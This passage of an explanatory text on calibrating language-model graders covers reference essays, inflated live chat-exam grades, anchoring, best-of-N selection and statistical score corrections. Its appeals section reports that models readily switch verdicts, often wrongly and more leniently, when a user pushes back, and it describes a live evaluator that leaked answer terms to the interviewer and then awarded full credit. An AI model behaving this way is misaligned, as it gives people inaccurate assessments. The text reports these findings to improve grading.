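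Using reference essays can also reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing thirty new essays only with six reference essays, in both orders, takes 360 comparisons, while comparing all the new essays with each other takes 870. The new essays then get their ratings from the comparisons with the reference essays, though essays that rank close together may need a direct comparison.

Reference essays also work with side-by-side rescoring. A batch of ten might contain seven new essays and three reference essays with human scores of 3, 5 and 8. If the grader scores those three 6, 7 and 9, its scores in that batch are too high, especially for weak work. If it scores them 1, 2 and 6, the instruction to differentiate has made it too harsh.

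A reference essay eventually has to be replaced, perhaps because students have obtained it. Before the old essay is retired, it should appear with the new one in at least one batch, so that the comparisons place the new essay on the existing scale.

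## Letting later evidence lower a score already given

Many graders score the same work more than once. A program may update a student's score after every answer in a conversation, score each new draft of an essay, or regrade an exam after an appeal. If the later steps can add points but never remove them, every mistake in the student's favour stays in the score.

### A chat exam with too many top grades

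In spring 2026, eleven students on a university course about AI took exams by typing to a chatbot, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. As Challen and Zilles (2026) describe in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, each exam used two copies of GPT-5.2, an interviewer that exchanged messages with the student and an evaluator that had the rubric. After every message, the evaluator updated its record of what the student had shown and sent the interviewer instructions on what to ask next.

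The evaluator marked each criterion as met, partly met or not started, depending on how much help the student needed. For example, a student who explains without prompting that the Turing test involves a questioner, a human and a machine meets the criterion for describing the set-up. A student who names them only after the interviewer asks who takes part gets "partly met", and one who only repeats what the interviewer said gets no credit. The overall grades were E (excellent), S (satisfactory), N (needs improvement) and U (unsatisfactory).

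The evaluator gave an E to 20 of the 40 graded attempts. After the semester, Challen and Zilles had a different model, Claude Fable 5, regrade the finished transcripts under the same rules without seeing the first grades. Claude Fable 5 gave an E to only 2. The two grades matched in 35% of attempts, and the most common change was from E to S.

This comparison changed both the model and the way of grading, so Challen and Zilles repeated the regrade with GPT-5.2, the model that had run the exams. The two regrades gave the same grade in 65% of attempts and were within one grade of each other in 39 of 40. Each matched the live grades only about a third of the time. So the difference came mainly from building up the grade turn by turn rather than from using a stricter model.

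This happened, for example, with a simulated student. Challen and Zilles wrote the student to know everything but give only one fact per question. Under the rubric it should get an S at most, but the live system gave it an E with every criterion met. While trying to get fuller answers, the evaluator had put terms from the reference answer into its advice to the interviewer, so the student received help and then full credit. When the finished transcript was graded afresh, the same student got an N.

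Repeated scoring also gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly marks a missing point as met in 5% of readings and never takes the credit back. After seven student messages, the median in these exams, the chance of a false credit is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, if the mistakes are independent. With a single reading at the end, the chance is 5%. The evaluator reread the whole conversation each time, so it could have withdrawn a credit, but evidently it did so too rarely. It also kept asking questions until every criterion was met or the student stopped improving. This is fair to students who start slowly, but it adds chances for a false credit.

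The regrades aren't necessarily correct. Challen and Zilles each graded ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed on six. They gave one transcript an E and an N, partly because they combined topic grades differently. One author was more lenient than both regrades, and the other was about as strict as they were. The live grades were within the two authors' range, at the lenient end. The exams also didn't count towards the course grade, so students may have put in less effort than usual.

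For the next version, Challen and Zilles plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation. A second reading of the whole transcript will set the final grade, and an instructor will review attempts on which the two disagree. At the disagreement rates in this test, the instructor would review about 65% of attempts, or about 20% if only differences of two or more grades were flagged. The extra reading costs little, since a typical exam used twenty model calls and cost 27 cents in total.

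### Credits that can be withdrawn

A live score can still be useful during an exam if every credit in it is provisional. For each credit, the program would store the student's exact words, their place in the conversation and the question that came just before them. Three findings could then remove or reduce the credit:

- the interviewer supplied the idea before the student did;
- the student later contradicted it;
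- the stored words don't support the credit when someone reads them in context.

Suppose an exam on the Turing test gives 2 points for a criterion that is met and 1 for one that is partly met.

| Criterion | Stored words | What a check finds | Points at first | Points after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | "A judge types to a person and a computer" | Nothing wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Purpose | "Yes, it's about imitating people" | The interviewer had just asked whether it was about imitating people | 2 | 0 |
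| Passing | "The judge can't tell which is which" | The student later says a machine passes by getting every answer right | 2 | 0 |

The score falls from 6 to 2. In the third row, the interviewer should first ask the student which answer they mean, because people sometimes misspeak. The student loses the points only if they stick with the wrong answer. A student who starts with a wrong answer and corrects it should gain points in the same way.

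A grader should also have to provide a quotation when it withdraws credit, or the check just makes the grader harsher. Song and colleagues had a strict and a lenient grader discuss their essay scores, and they gave the lenient one sensible instructions. It had to lower its score on any criterion it had rated highly without evidence, accept only criticisms of flaws it could find in the essay, and keep its score if the strict grader's case was weak. Even with these instructions, the discussions lowered the scores too much, as described earlier.

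When the conversation ends, a new call to the model sets the final score from the whole transcript and the rubric, without the running score or the stored credits. If the result for a criterion differs from those earlier records, a person can look at the stored words and decide. The chat exam supports this fresh reading, but the case for storing evidence rests more on reasoning than on results.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

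The final reader shouldn't see the running score because it could anchor the new score, just as an example's score can. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models used a 0-to-5 scale to grade 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional.

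Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers picked that score at random between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. They collected 185,271 valid gradings.

| Model | Average change in score | Change in share scoring 4 or more (percentage points) |
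|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For all of the eight models except Llama-3.1-8B, the scores fell by more than the choice of texts could easily explain, though two of those drops were tiny.

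The size of the earlier score sometimes mattered little. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when it was told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it was also shown a prior score. A prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. On a summarisation task, though, each extra point in the prior score raised the new one by about 0.27 points, which is closer to the usual meaning of anchoring.

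Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summarisation task, a warning to disregard all earlier scores and a step-by-step analysis of each criterion. Neither reduced the effect of the prior score, which lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points with no remedy, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the analysis. With the warning, the new score no longer rose and fell with the old one, but it was still lower on average. They tested one model on one task, so either remedy might work elsewhere.

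Every prior score was below 4, so the experiment doesn't show that a high earlier score keeps a later one high, as a ratchet would. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the same prompts added an attempt number. Without human scores for the texts, nobody knows which grades were more accurate.

A second test, which is closer to the ratchet, had GPT-4.1 check whether 222 marketing messages followed the rules. An older classifier had labelled all of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did, so seeing the wrong label (along with the other revision details) reduced corrections by about 48%. The warning helped in this domain. On 219 other messages, a false earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning but didn't lower it with the warning.

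Since the warning helped in one place but not the other, it's safer to leave earlier scores out of the prompt. This requires nothing extra, and it works whether the old score would have raised or lowered the new one.

### The highest of several noisy scores

A ratchet can also form when no grader sees an earlier score. Many writing programs produce several drafts, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose ten drafts all deserve a 6, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the draft that is kept scores about 6.77 on average, even though it is no better than the others.

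The excess in the winning draft's score grows slowly with the number of drafts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum as 1.03 standard deviations for four drafts and 1.77 for sixteen. If the grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner's score is about 0.5 points too high with four drafts and 0.9 points too high with sixteen.

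If the drafts really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Write s for the standard deviation of the drafts' true quality, e for that of the scoring error and k for the expected maximum. When both follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by an average of

k·e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

With ten drafts and s = e = 0.5, this is 0.54 points. The winner's score is then about 1.09 points above the average draft's true quality, and half of that lead is due to luck.

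The program can remove the excess by scoring the winning draft again with a fresh call and discarding the first score. The new score's error didn't affect which draft won, so it averages zero. Averaging the two scores would leave half of the excess, and keeping the higher one would prevent the score from ever falling. One fresh score still has an error of 0.5 points, but averaging four fresh scores cuts that to 0.25.

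Regrading the winning draft in a fresh call removes only errors that vary from call to call. If the grader always overrates long drafts, the winner will probably be long, and the same grader will overrate it again. Catching that error takes a different grader or a person.

The same thing happens when a program revises one draft repeatedly and replaces it only if the new version scores higher. The recorded score then never falls, even if the draft gets worse. Hu and Tang tested such loops on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions. The program scored each by how many test questions it helped answer correctly, and kept the best if it beat the current version.

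With 16 test questions, the final recorded score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A fixed rule decided whether each answer was right, so the errors came mostly from having so few questions. In one test, the loop started from an already good instruction. With 16 questions, it reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

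Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. Stricter rules for accepting a new version, such as making it win again on a second set of questions, generally didn't produce better instructions.

### Who appeals, and which way the scores move

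Appeals let people correct a bad score, but almost nobody appeals a mark that is too high. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a programming course at a Turkish university where language models graded about 850 papers and students filed 185 appeals. The appealed papers averaged 21.6 out of 100. Language models reviewed each appeal and changed 137 of the grades, which raised the average to 34.4.

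Aytutuldu and colleagues don't say how many marks, if any, went down. Some of the appeals look justified, such as complaints about zero marks for partly correct answers. But no human marker regraded the appealed papers, and the reviewing model received the first evaluation and the student's objection together, so it is hard to tell whether a given student corrected a real mistake or was just persuasive.

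Reviewers of research papers also raise scores much more often than they lower them. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers can change their ratings after authors reply to the reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that reviewers in 2025 raised 30% of the ratings on papers that stayed in the competition and lowered 1.5%.

| First rating, compared with the paper's other ratings | Raised | Lowered |
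|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| At least 2.5 points above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Authors write rebuttals to harsh reviews but not to generous ones, and reviewers raised very low ratings ten times as often as they lowered very high ones. If reviewers were only correcting unusual ratings, they would do both about equally often.

Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated what such changes would do if reviewers learned nothing new about the papers. Each simulated rating changed in the same way as a real one with a similar starting point. The correlation between reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. More agreement between graders after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that their scores have become more accurate.

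Real rebuttals contain information, so this simulation doesn't show that they do harm. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that clarifications backed by evidence were most strongly linked to higher ratings, while vague or defensive replies had little effect. It estimates that about 20% of accepted papers benefited from higher ratings after a rebuttal. But the best predictors of a rating change were the reviewer's first rating and the other reviewers' ratings, so some reviewers were probably moving towards the group.

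Making the reviews more specific doesn't seem to change this much. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which language models suggested improvements to about half of the reviews. During the rebuttal, 31.7% of the reviewers who received suggestions edited a score, compared with 30.6% of the others. The share of papers accepted didn't differ significantly.

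### How to hear an appeal

Language models easily change their answers when someone argues with them. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a conflicting answer. The models accepted that answer more often when it came as a user's reply than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. They were also more likely to accept it when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual objections persuaded them more than formal ones, even with little to support them.

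*Jagged Judges* (2026) found a similar weakness in nine leading models judging difficult questions, such as whether a text was toxic. When pressure changed a verdict, the new verdict was wrong more often than right. On five-point scales, the changed scores tended to be more lenient.

An appeal should therefore go to new grader calls instead of being a chat with the grader that gave the mark. The first call can regrade the work without being shown the old mark or the complaint. The second can then check the student's specific objection, such as "my loop does handle an empty list", against the work. It is given the objection and the grader's original finding side by side, without labels showing who made which claim. A student who points out a real oversight should still win, but not one who is merely persistent.

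### Whether a regrade may lower the mark

Suppose an essay deserves a 6, every score has a random error of 0.5 points as before, and the student appeals. The final score depends on how the school uses the second score.

| First score | Keep the higher score | Average the two | Use the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 6.04 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| 6.0 | 6.20 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 6.5 | 6.54 | 6.25 | 6.00 |

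These are the average final marks. Keeping the higher score brings the unlucky student in the first row very close to the deserved mark, but it never lowers the mark of the lucky student in the last row. If everyone appealed, the average mark would be 0.28 points too high, even if the grader were not lenient.

The inflation may be small in practice. The number of appeals in the programming course was about 22% of the number of papers. If a random 22% of students appealed, keeping the higher score would raise the class average by about 0.06 points. Students whose marks were too low by chance are more likely to appeal, so the real rise would be somewhat larger, but more of it would come from correcting those marks.

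One argument for letting marks fall is that a mark should describe the work, whether the first mark was too high or too low. Another is fairness to people who didn't appeal. When places are limited, as at a conference or in a scholarship competition, each raised score can push someone else out. Also, if an appeal can't lower a mark, students have a reason to appeal every one, and hearing those appeals burdens everyone.

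But the risk of a lower mark may frighten off students with a good case, especially those who can't judge how strong it is. The mistake was also the school's, and a student may already have relied on the mark. None of the 49 students who answered a survey in the programming course expressed confidence in the grader's fairness, and 43 opposed using it again. Those students would probably see the threat of a lower mark as a way to silence complaints.

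For ordinary coursework, the case for never lowering an appealed mark seems stronger, because the inflation is small and the fear of losing marks could be harmful. In a competition for fixed places, the new score should be able to replace the old one whether it is higher or lower, as long as applicants know this in advance and a person confirms any drop.

Appeals don't reveal marks that are too high, so someone has to look for them. Before releasing any results, the school can regrade a random sample of work that nobody appealed, including some with top marks. Students haven't seen their scores at that stage, so lowering one doesn't take away a mark they thought they had. If an appeal shows that the rubric penalizes a valid answer, the school should regrade everyone who gave that answer, whether or not they appealed.

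## Correcting scores statistically after grading

A school that has human scores for a reference set of essays can use them to correct the grader's scores on the rest. The school fits a formula to the human and grader scores in that set, then uses it to correct the other scores without running the grader again.

These corrections take almost no compute and can lower scores as easily as raise them. The simplest correction moves every score by the same amount. More flexible ones can adjust low, medium and high scores by different amounts.

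### Five corrections for the same eight essays

Suppose a grader and a human marker have both scored eight essays out of 10.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Human | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On these eight essays, the grader's scores average 7 and the human marker's average 5. The grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, half the human marker's 2.4, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.75. The next table shows how five corrections change each grader score. Typical error is the root-mean-square error across the eight essays, which was 2.6 before correction.

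| Grader's score | Constant shift | Linear regression | Spread matching | Isotonic regression | Quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.25 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Average over the essays | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Typical error | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

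**A constant shift** subtracts the mean signed error, here 2 points. It removes an offset but does not correct compression, so the corrected scores still run only from 3 to 7. It can also produce impossible scores, since a raw score of 1 would become −1.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) avoids impossible scores with an ordered logistic model. The model assumes a hidden continuous scale, divided at fitted cutpoints into the scores that graders can give. A harsh grader shifts the hidden value down, which makes low scores more likely but never produces a score outside the allowed range. The method also gives a range of plausible values for the shift, so a school can see whether it could be due to chance. The examples illustrate the method on simulated data, so they don't show how well it performs on real graders.

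**Linear regression** predicts the human score from the grader's with the straight line that has the smallest squared error. Its slope is the correlation times the human standard deviation divided by the grader's, which is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 here. The line passes through both averages:

corrected score = 5 + 1.5 × (raw score − 7)

Morandi fits this line using Bayesian methods, starting from a weak assumption that the raw scores need no correction, which the human scores can override. Each corrected score comes with an interval for its uncertainty. The line's coefficients are easy to misread. The formula above equals 1.5 × raw score − 5.5, but the grader is 2 points too generous on average, not 5.5. A slope below 1 means the grader's scores are too spread out or too noisy for predicting human scores, even if they look compressed.

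**Spread matching** rescales the scores so that their mean and standard deviation equal those of the human scores. The slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, which here is 2. The formula doesn't use the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it would stretch random guesses with the same standard deviation just as much.

**Isotonic regression** requires only that a higher raw score never get a lower corrected one, so the fit need not be a straight line. It starts with the average human score at each raw score: 2, 2.5, 7, 5.5 and 8. The drop from 7 to 5.5 breaks the rule, so the method gives all four essays at those two raw scores their average human score, 6.25. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that this procedure exactly preserves the average human score in the reference set.

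It can correct errors that a straight line can't, such as those of a grader that scores good essays accurately but bad ones too high. But it can also fit chance patterns in the data. Its typical error is the smallest in the table partly because it is the most flexible method and was fitted to these eight essays. New essays might not follow the same pattern.

Statistical correction can also narrow the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three language models scored medical diagnoses more strictly than panels of experts did. Isotonic regression removed the average difference, but it raised all the scores towards the maximum of 5, which narrowed their range. The three models also agreed with each other more afterwards, though that is weak evidence of accuracy because the correction had fitted all three to the same experts' scores.

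**Quantile mapping** works like the rank mapping described earlier, giving each raw score the human score at the same position in the ranking. Its formula is

corrected score = F_human⁻¹(F_grader(raw score))

where F_grader is the share of the grader's scores at or below the raw score, and F_human⁻¹ finds the human score at that position. A raw 6 is at or above three of the eight grader scores. The third-lowest human score is 4, so every 6 becomes a 4. This rule uses the highest position in each group of ties, which is why the average in the table rises to 5.6. Averaging the human scores across all the tied positions would turn a 6 into a 3 and bring the overall average back to 5. RULERS, described earlier, uses the same idea in its last stage.

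Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 corrections using about 62,600 scores from four graders on five-point scales. Fourteen significantly improved on the raw scores, and quantile mapping ranked first overall. Its lead partly reflects the choice of measures, because one of them was the distance scores would have to move to reproduce the human distribution, which quantile mapping minimises. Sunkavalli found that simpler corrections worked better on essays from Brazil's national exam. Quantile mapping cut the typical error from 191 points to 178, while shifting every score by a constant cut it to 160 and fitting a straight line cut it to 154. The exam's long scale probably made the mapping more likely to overfit than a five-point scale would.

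### Smaller errors or a wider spread

Regression and spread matching are both straight lines, but they serve different purposes. Write μ for the average human score, σ for the human standard deviation and r for the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a raw score lies above the grader's average. Then

regression gives μ + rσz

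spread matching gives μ + σz

Since z has a standard deviation of 1, the regression scores have a standard deviation of only rσ. Spread matching restores the full σ.

The price is a larger error. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance of z with the human scores is rσ. Both corrections have the right average, so their mean squared errors are

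regression: σ² + r²σ² − 2r²σ² = σ²(1 − r²)

spread matching: σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

With r = 0.5 and σ = 10, regression has a typical error of 8.7 points, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 5. Spread matching has a typical error of 10, the same as giving every essay the average score. When r is below 0.5, spread-matched scores are typically further from the human scores than the average score is.

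Neither correction gives balanced errors, where essays at every level of quality receive the right score on average. Balancing the errors requires an even larger standard deviation of scores, σ/r, which raises the mean squared error to σ²(1/r² − 1). The table gives the typical errors when σ is 10.

| Correlation | Regression | Spread matching | Balanced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 31.8 |
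| 0.5 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

A correction can be fair to the essays that deserve a low score or to the essays that receive one, but not to both. The choice matters a lot when the correlation between the grader's scores and the deserved scores is 0.5, but hardly matters when it is 0.9. Suppose the average is 60 and both sets of scores follow bell curves.

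| Correction, with r = 0.5 | Average score given to essays that deserve 40 | Average score deserved by essays that are given 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 55 | 40 |
| Spread matching | 50 | 50 |
| Balanced errors | 40 | 55 |

Regression overrates weak essays by 15 points on average, but essays that get a 40 deserve it on average. With balanced errors, weak essays get the right score on average, but many of the 40s go to decent essays that the grader misjudged. In practice, random variation in the human scores also lowers r, so some of these errors come from the human markers.

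The same conflict appears with pass marks. If the pass mark is 50, about 16% of these students deserve to fail. Regression fails only 2%. Spread matching fails 16%, which is the right proportion, but about six in ten of the students it fails deserve to pass. It would be reasonable for estimating the failure rate, but very poor for deciding which students fail.

Some projects need a realistic spread of scores more than accurate individual scores. *NaiAD* (2026), a dataset about advertising in chatbot answers, used a correction that minimised squared error, but this pulled extreme scores towards the middle. *NaiAD* then adjusted the scores to match the mean and standard deviation of a small human-scored set. This restores variety to a dataset, but doesn't show that any particular answer has the right score.

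Let k be the standard deviation of the grader's scores divided by that of the human scores. The formulas show that regression widens the raw scores if r is greater than k and narrows them if r is less than k. For a compressed grader, spread matching has a smaller squared error than a constant shift only if r is greater than (1 + k)/2. In the eight essays, k is 0.5 and r is 0.75, which equals (1 + k)/2, so spread matching and the constant shift had the same typical error.

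### A test on 761 university assignments

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* tested both a shift and spread matching on coursework and exam essays. Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities had already marked from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked them without seeing any scored examples. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose prompts and fit corrections, and kept 608 for the final test.

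All three models compressed the marks. When the human mark rose by 10 points, a model's mark rose by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models marked too low overall, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, but marked the weakest work far too high.

| Human mark | Average error of the machine marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Each assignment had only one human mark, so luck in that mark makes the models' errors at both ends of the scale look larger than they are, though it probably doesn't explain all of them. Earlier studies of psychology marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between markers. Even with a reliability of 0.5, near the bottom of that range, the corrected slope for the three models' combined marks would be about 0.54, still far below 1.

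All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent, so averaging their marks didn't reliably beat the best single model. Regrading with the same model wouldn't have helped either, since each model gave almost the same mark every time. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

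Corsi and colleagues also tried to fix the compression by changing the prompt. They tested 27 prompts on 146 assignments, combining three amounts of rubric detail, three ways of scoring and three treatments of the mark distribution. One treatment gave no information about past marks. Another gave the share of earlier work in each grade band. At Nottingham, for example, 9% of earlier work had received 70 or more and 50% had received marks in the 60s. The last added a warning that language models tend to squeeze marks into the middle and the instruction "Use the full range of the marking scale where the evidence warrants it."

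| Effect on the marks, in points | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving past shares: mean absolute error | −0.46 | −0.48 | +0.01 |
| Giving past shares: average mark | +0.06 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Adding the warning: mean absolute error | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Adding the warning: average mark | −0.32 | +0.19 | −0.22 |

The past shares made Claude and Gemini slightly more accurate. They didn't help GPT-5.4 and lowered its marks, which were already too low. On average, the warning increased every model's error, clearly for Claude, though the increases for the other two could be chance. GPT-5.4's best single prompt contained the warning, but it was only negligibly better than the next best. Corsi and colleagues tested the warning only together with the past shares, so it might do better alone. The full rubric didn't help either, and it raised Gemini's mean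 absolute error by 1.26 points.

The statistical corrections had larger effects. The table shows Claude's results on the 608 test assignments.

| Correction | QWK | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| Add 3.9 points | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Match the human mean and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding a constant improved both measures. It also cut the mean absolute error by about 0.37 points for GPT-5.4 and for the models' weighted average, but had no reliable effect for Gemini, which had the smallest offset. Stretching the marks raised Claude's QWK further but made its mean absolute error larger than with no correction. Compared with only adding a constant, stretching raised the weighted average's QWK by 0.043 but also increased its mean absolute error by 1.15 points.

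The rules above help explain this. The table applies them to the weighted average, using the reported rank correlations to approximate r.

| University | Correlation | Stretch that matches the human spread | Correlation needed for that stretch to beat a shift | Stretch with the smallest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.68 | 2.11 | 0.74 | 1.43 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.39 | 1.91 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
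| Nottingham | 0.48 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

None of the correlations was high enough for full stretching to reduce the error. A milder stretch would probably have helped at Cambridge. At the other two universities, the marks that minimise squared error would be even more compressed than the raw ones, because the models' marks contained too little information to justify large differences between students.

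However, the shift worsens the overrating of weak work, because it adds 3.9 points to every mark, including those of the weakest assignments, which were already much too high. Its benefit comes from the many middling and strong assignments that Claude had marked too low.

### A formula that raises bad scores

A correction can also make things worse if nobody checks it at both ends of the scale. Angulo de Lafuente, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-P2P v7.0*, describe a platform where AI agents write and review research papers. They observed that language models inflate scores by about 1.5 to 2 points out of 10, and they correct for this with

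corrected score = 0.82 × raw score + 0.5

| Raw score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 7.1 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 8.7 | −1.3 |

The formula lowers high scores but raises every score below about 2.8. Even a perfect 10 loses only 1.3 points, less than the inflation the formula is supposed to remove. If a paper deserves a 3 and receives a 5, the formula lowers the score to 4.6. It also shrinks every gap between papers' scores by 18%, so scores that were already compressed become more compressed.

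Angulo de Lafuente and colleagues say that the narrower range is intentional. They want to keep trivial papers from scoring above about 7, and they say no paper on the platform has deserved a 10. Narrowing could be right if the raw scores are noisy, since regression on human scores might also give a slope of 0.82. But a regression line maps the average raw score to the average human score. If the raw scores averaged 7 and were inflated by 1.75 points on average, the line would turn a 7 into 5.25, whereas the formula turns it into 6.24. With the same slope, the constant would have to be about −0.5 instead of +0.5.

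### Errors in the ranking

None of the five corrections in the first table can reverse the order in which the grader ranked two essays. The human marker gave essay A a 2 and essay B a 1, while the grader gave them a 5 and a 6. A correction like this can give both essays the same score, but it can't put B below A. The same problem occurs at the top, where the grader placed essay F above two much better essays.

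In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg tested what this means for choosing the best of four answers to the same question. One measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that a grader achieves. Across five graders, isotonic regression raised the correlation with the reference scores by about 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. The corrected scores fitted the reference scale better but led to almost exactly the same choices. Subasic and colleagues found a similar result for scores in general, with a median rank correlation of 0.494 before and after correction.

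A correction can change the order of answers only if it uses information other than the score. Landesberg added the length of each answer, and recovery rose by 2.6 points. But among pairs of answers with different corrected scores, the share ranked correctly fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties, and an arbitrary tie-break can raise recovery even when it doesn't track quality very well.

Length helped much more with school essays. After correction on 100 human-scored essays, the average of the three best models tested by Rangel and Davalos had a QWK of 0.621. Adding length raised it to 0.758, slightly above the agreement between two human raters. But length alone reached 0.688, higher than the corrected model scores. A student could raise such a score by writing more, and the link between length and quality varies between essay questions.

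Extra information can instead remove a preference that the grader shouldn't have. Corsi and colleagues found that their models gave higher marks to assignments with certain patterns of sentence complexity and readability, while the human marks showed no such link. Writing style, length and university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. A correction could subtract the effect of sentence complexity, though the researchers didn't test one. Such a correction wouldn't help when a grader misses a false claim, because no feature of the writing reveals the mistake.

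### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes a school or developer needs only the share of work that passes. For this, it has to know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable work that the grader passes. Specificity is the share of unacceptable work that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true pass rate with

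true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula used earlier for comments on faulty programs, with different names. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 54% of the work, the true rate is (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6, or 40%. If it passes 84%, the true rate is (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6, or 90%.

The same grader is therefore too generous to the weak class, where it has many bad answers to pass by mistake, and too harsh on the strong class, where it has many good answers to fail by mistake. The two kinds of mistake cancel when 75% of the work is acceptable. Anyone who looked only at the strong class might make the grader more lenient, which would raise the weak class's pass rate even further.

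Simpler corrections give wrong estimates when the classes differ. Suppose the school has human verdicts only for the weak class, where the grader's pass rate is 14 points too high. Subtracting 14 points from the strong class's pass rate would give 70%, but the true rate is 90%. The school could instead assume that, as in the weak class, two-thirds of passed answers and about 9% of failed answers are acceptable. That gives an even worse estimate of 57% for the strong class.

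Lee and colleagues' formula avoids this error as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both classes. They can differ if, for example, bad answers in the strong class are subtler and harder to catch. Regression lines have a similar weakness to the simpler corrections, because a line fitted on a weak class pulls a strong class's scores towards the weak class's average.

As before, the division magnifies uncertainty, especially when the grader is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.1, a 3-point change in the observed rate moves the estimate by 30 points. Small samples can produce an estimate below 0% or above 100%, so the result needs a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the new verdicts and in the two error rates.

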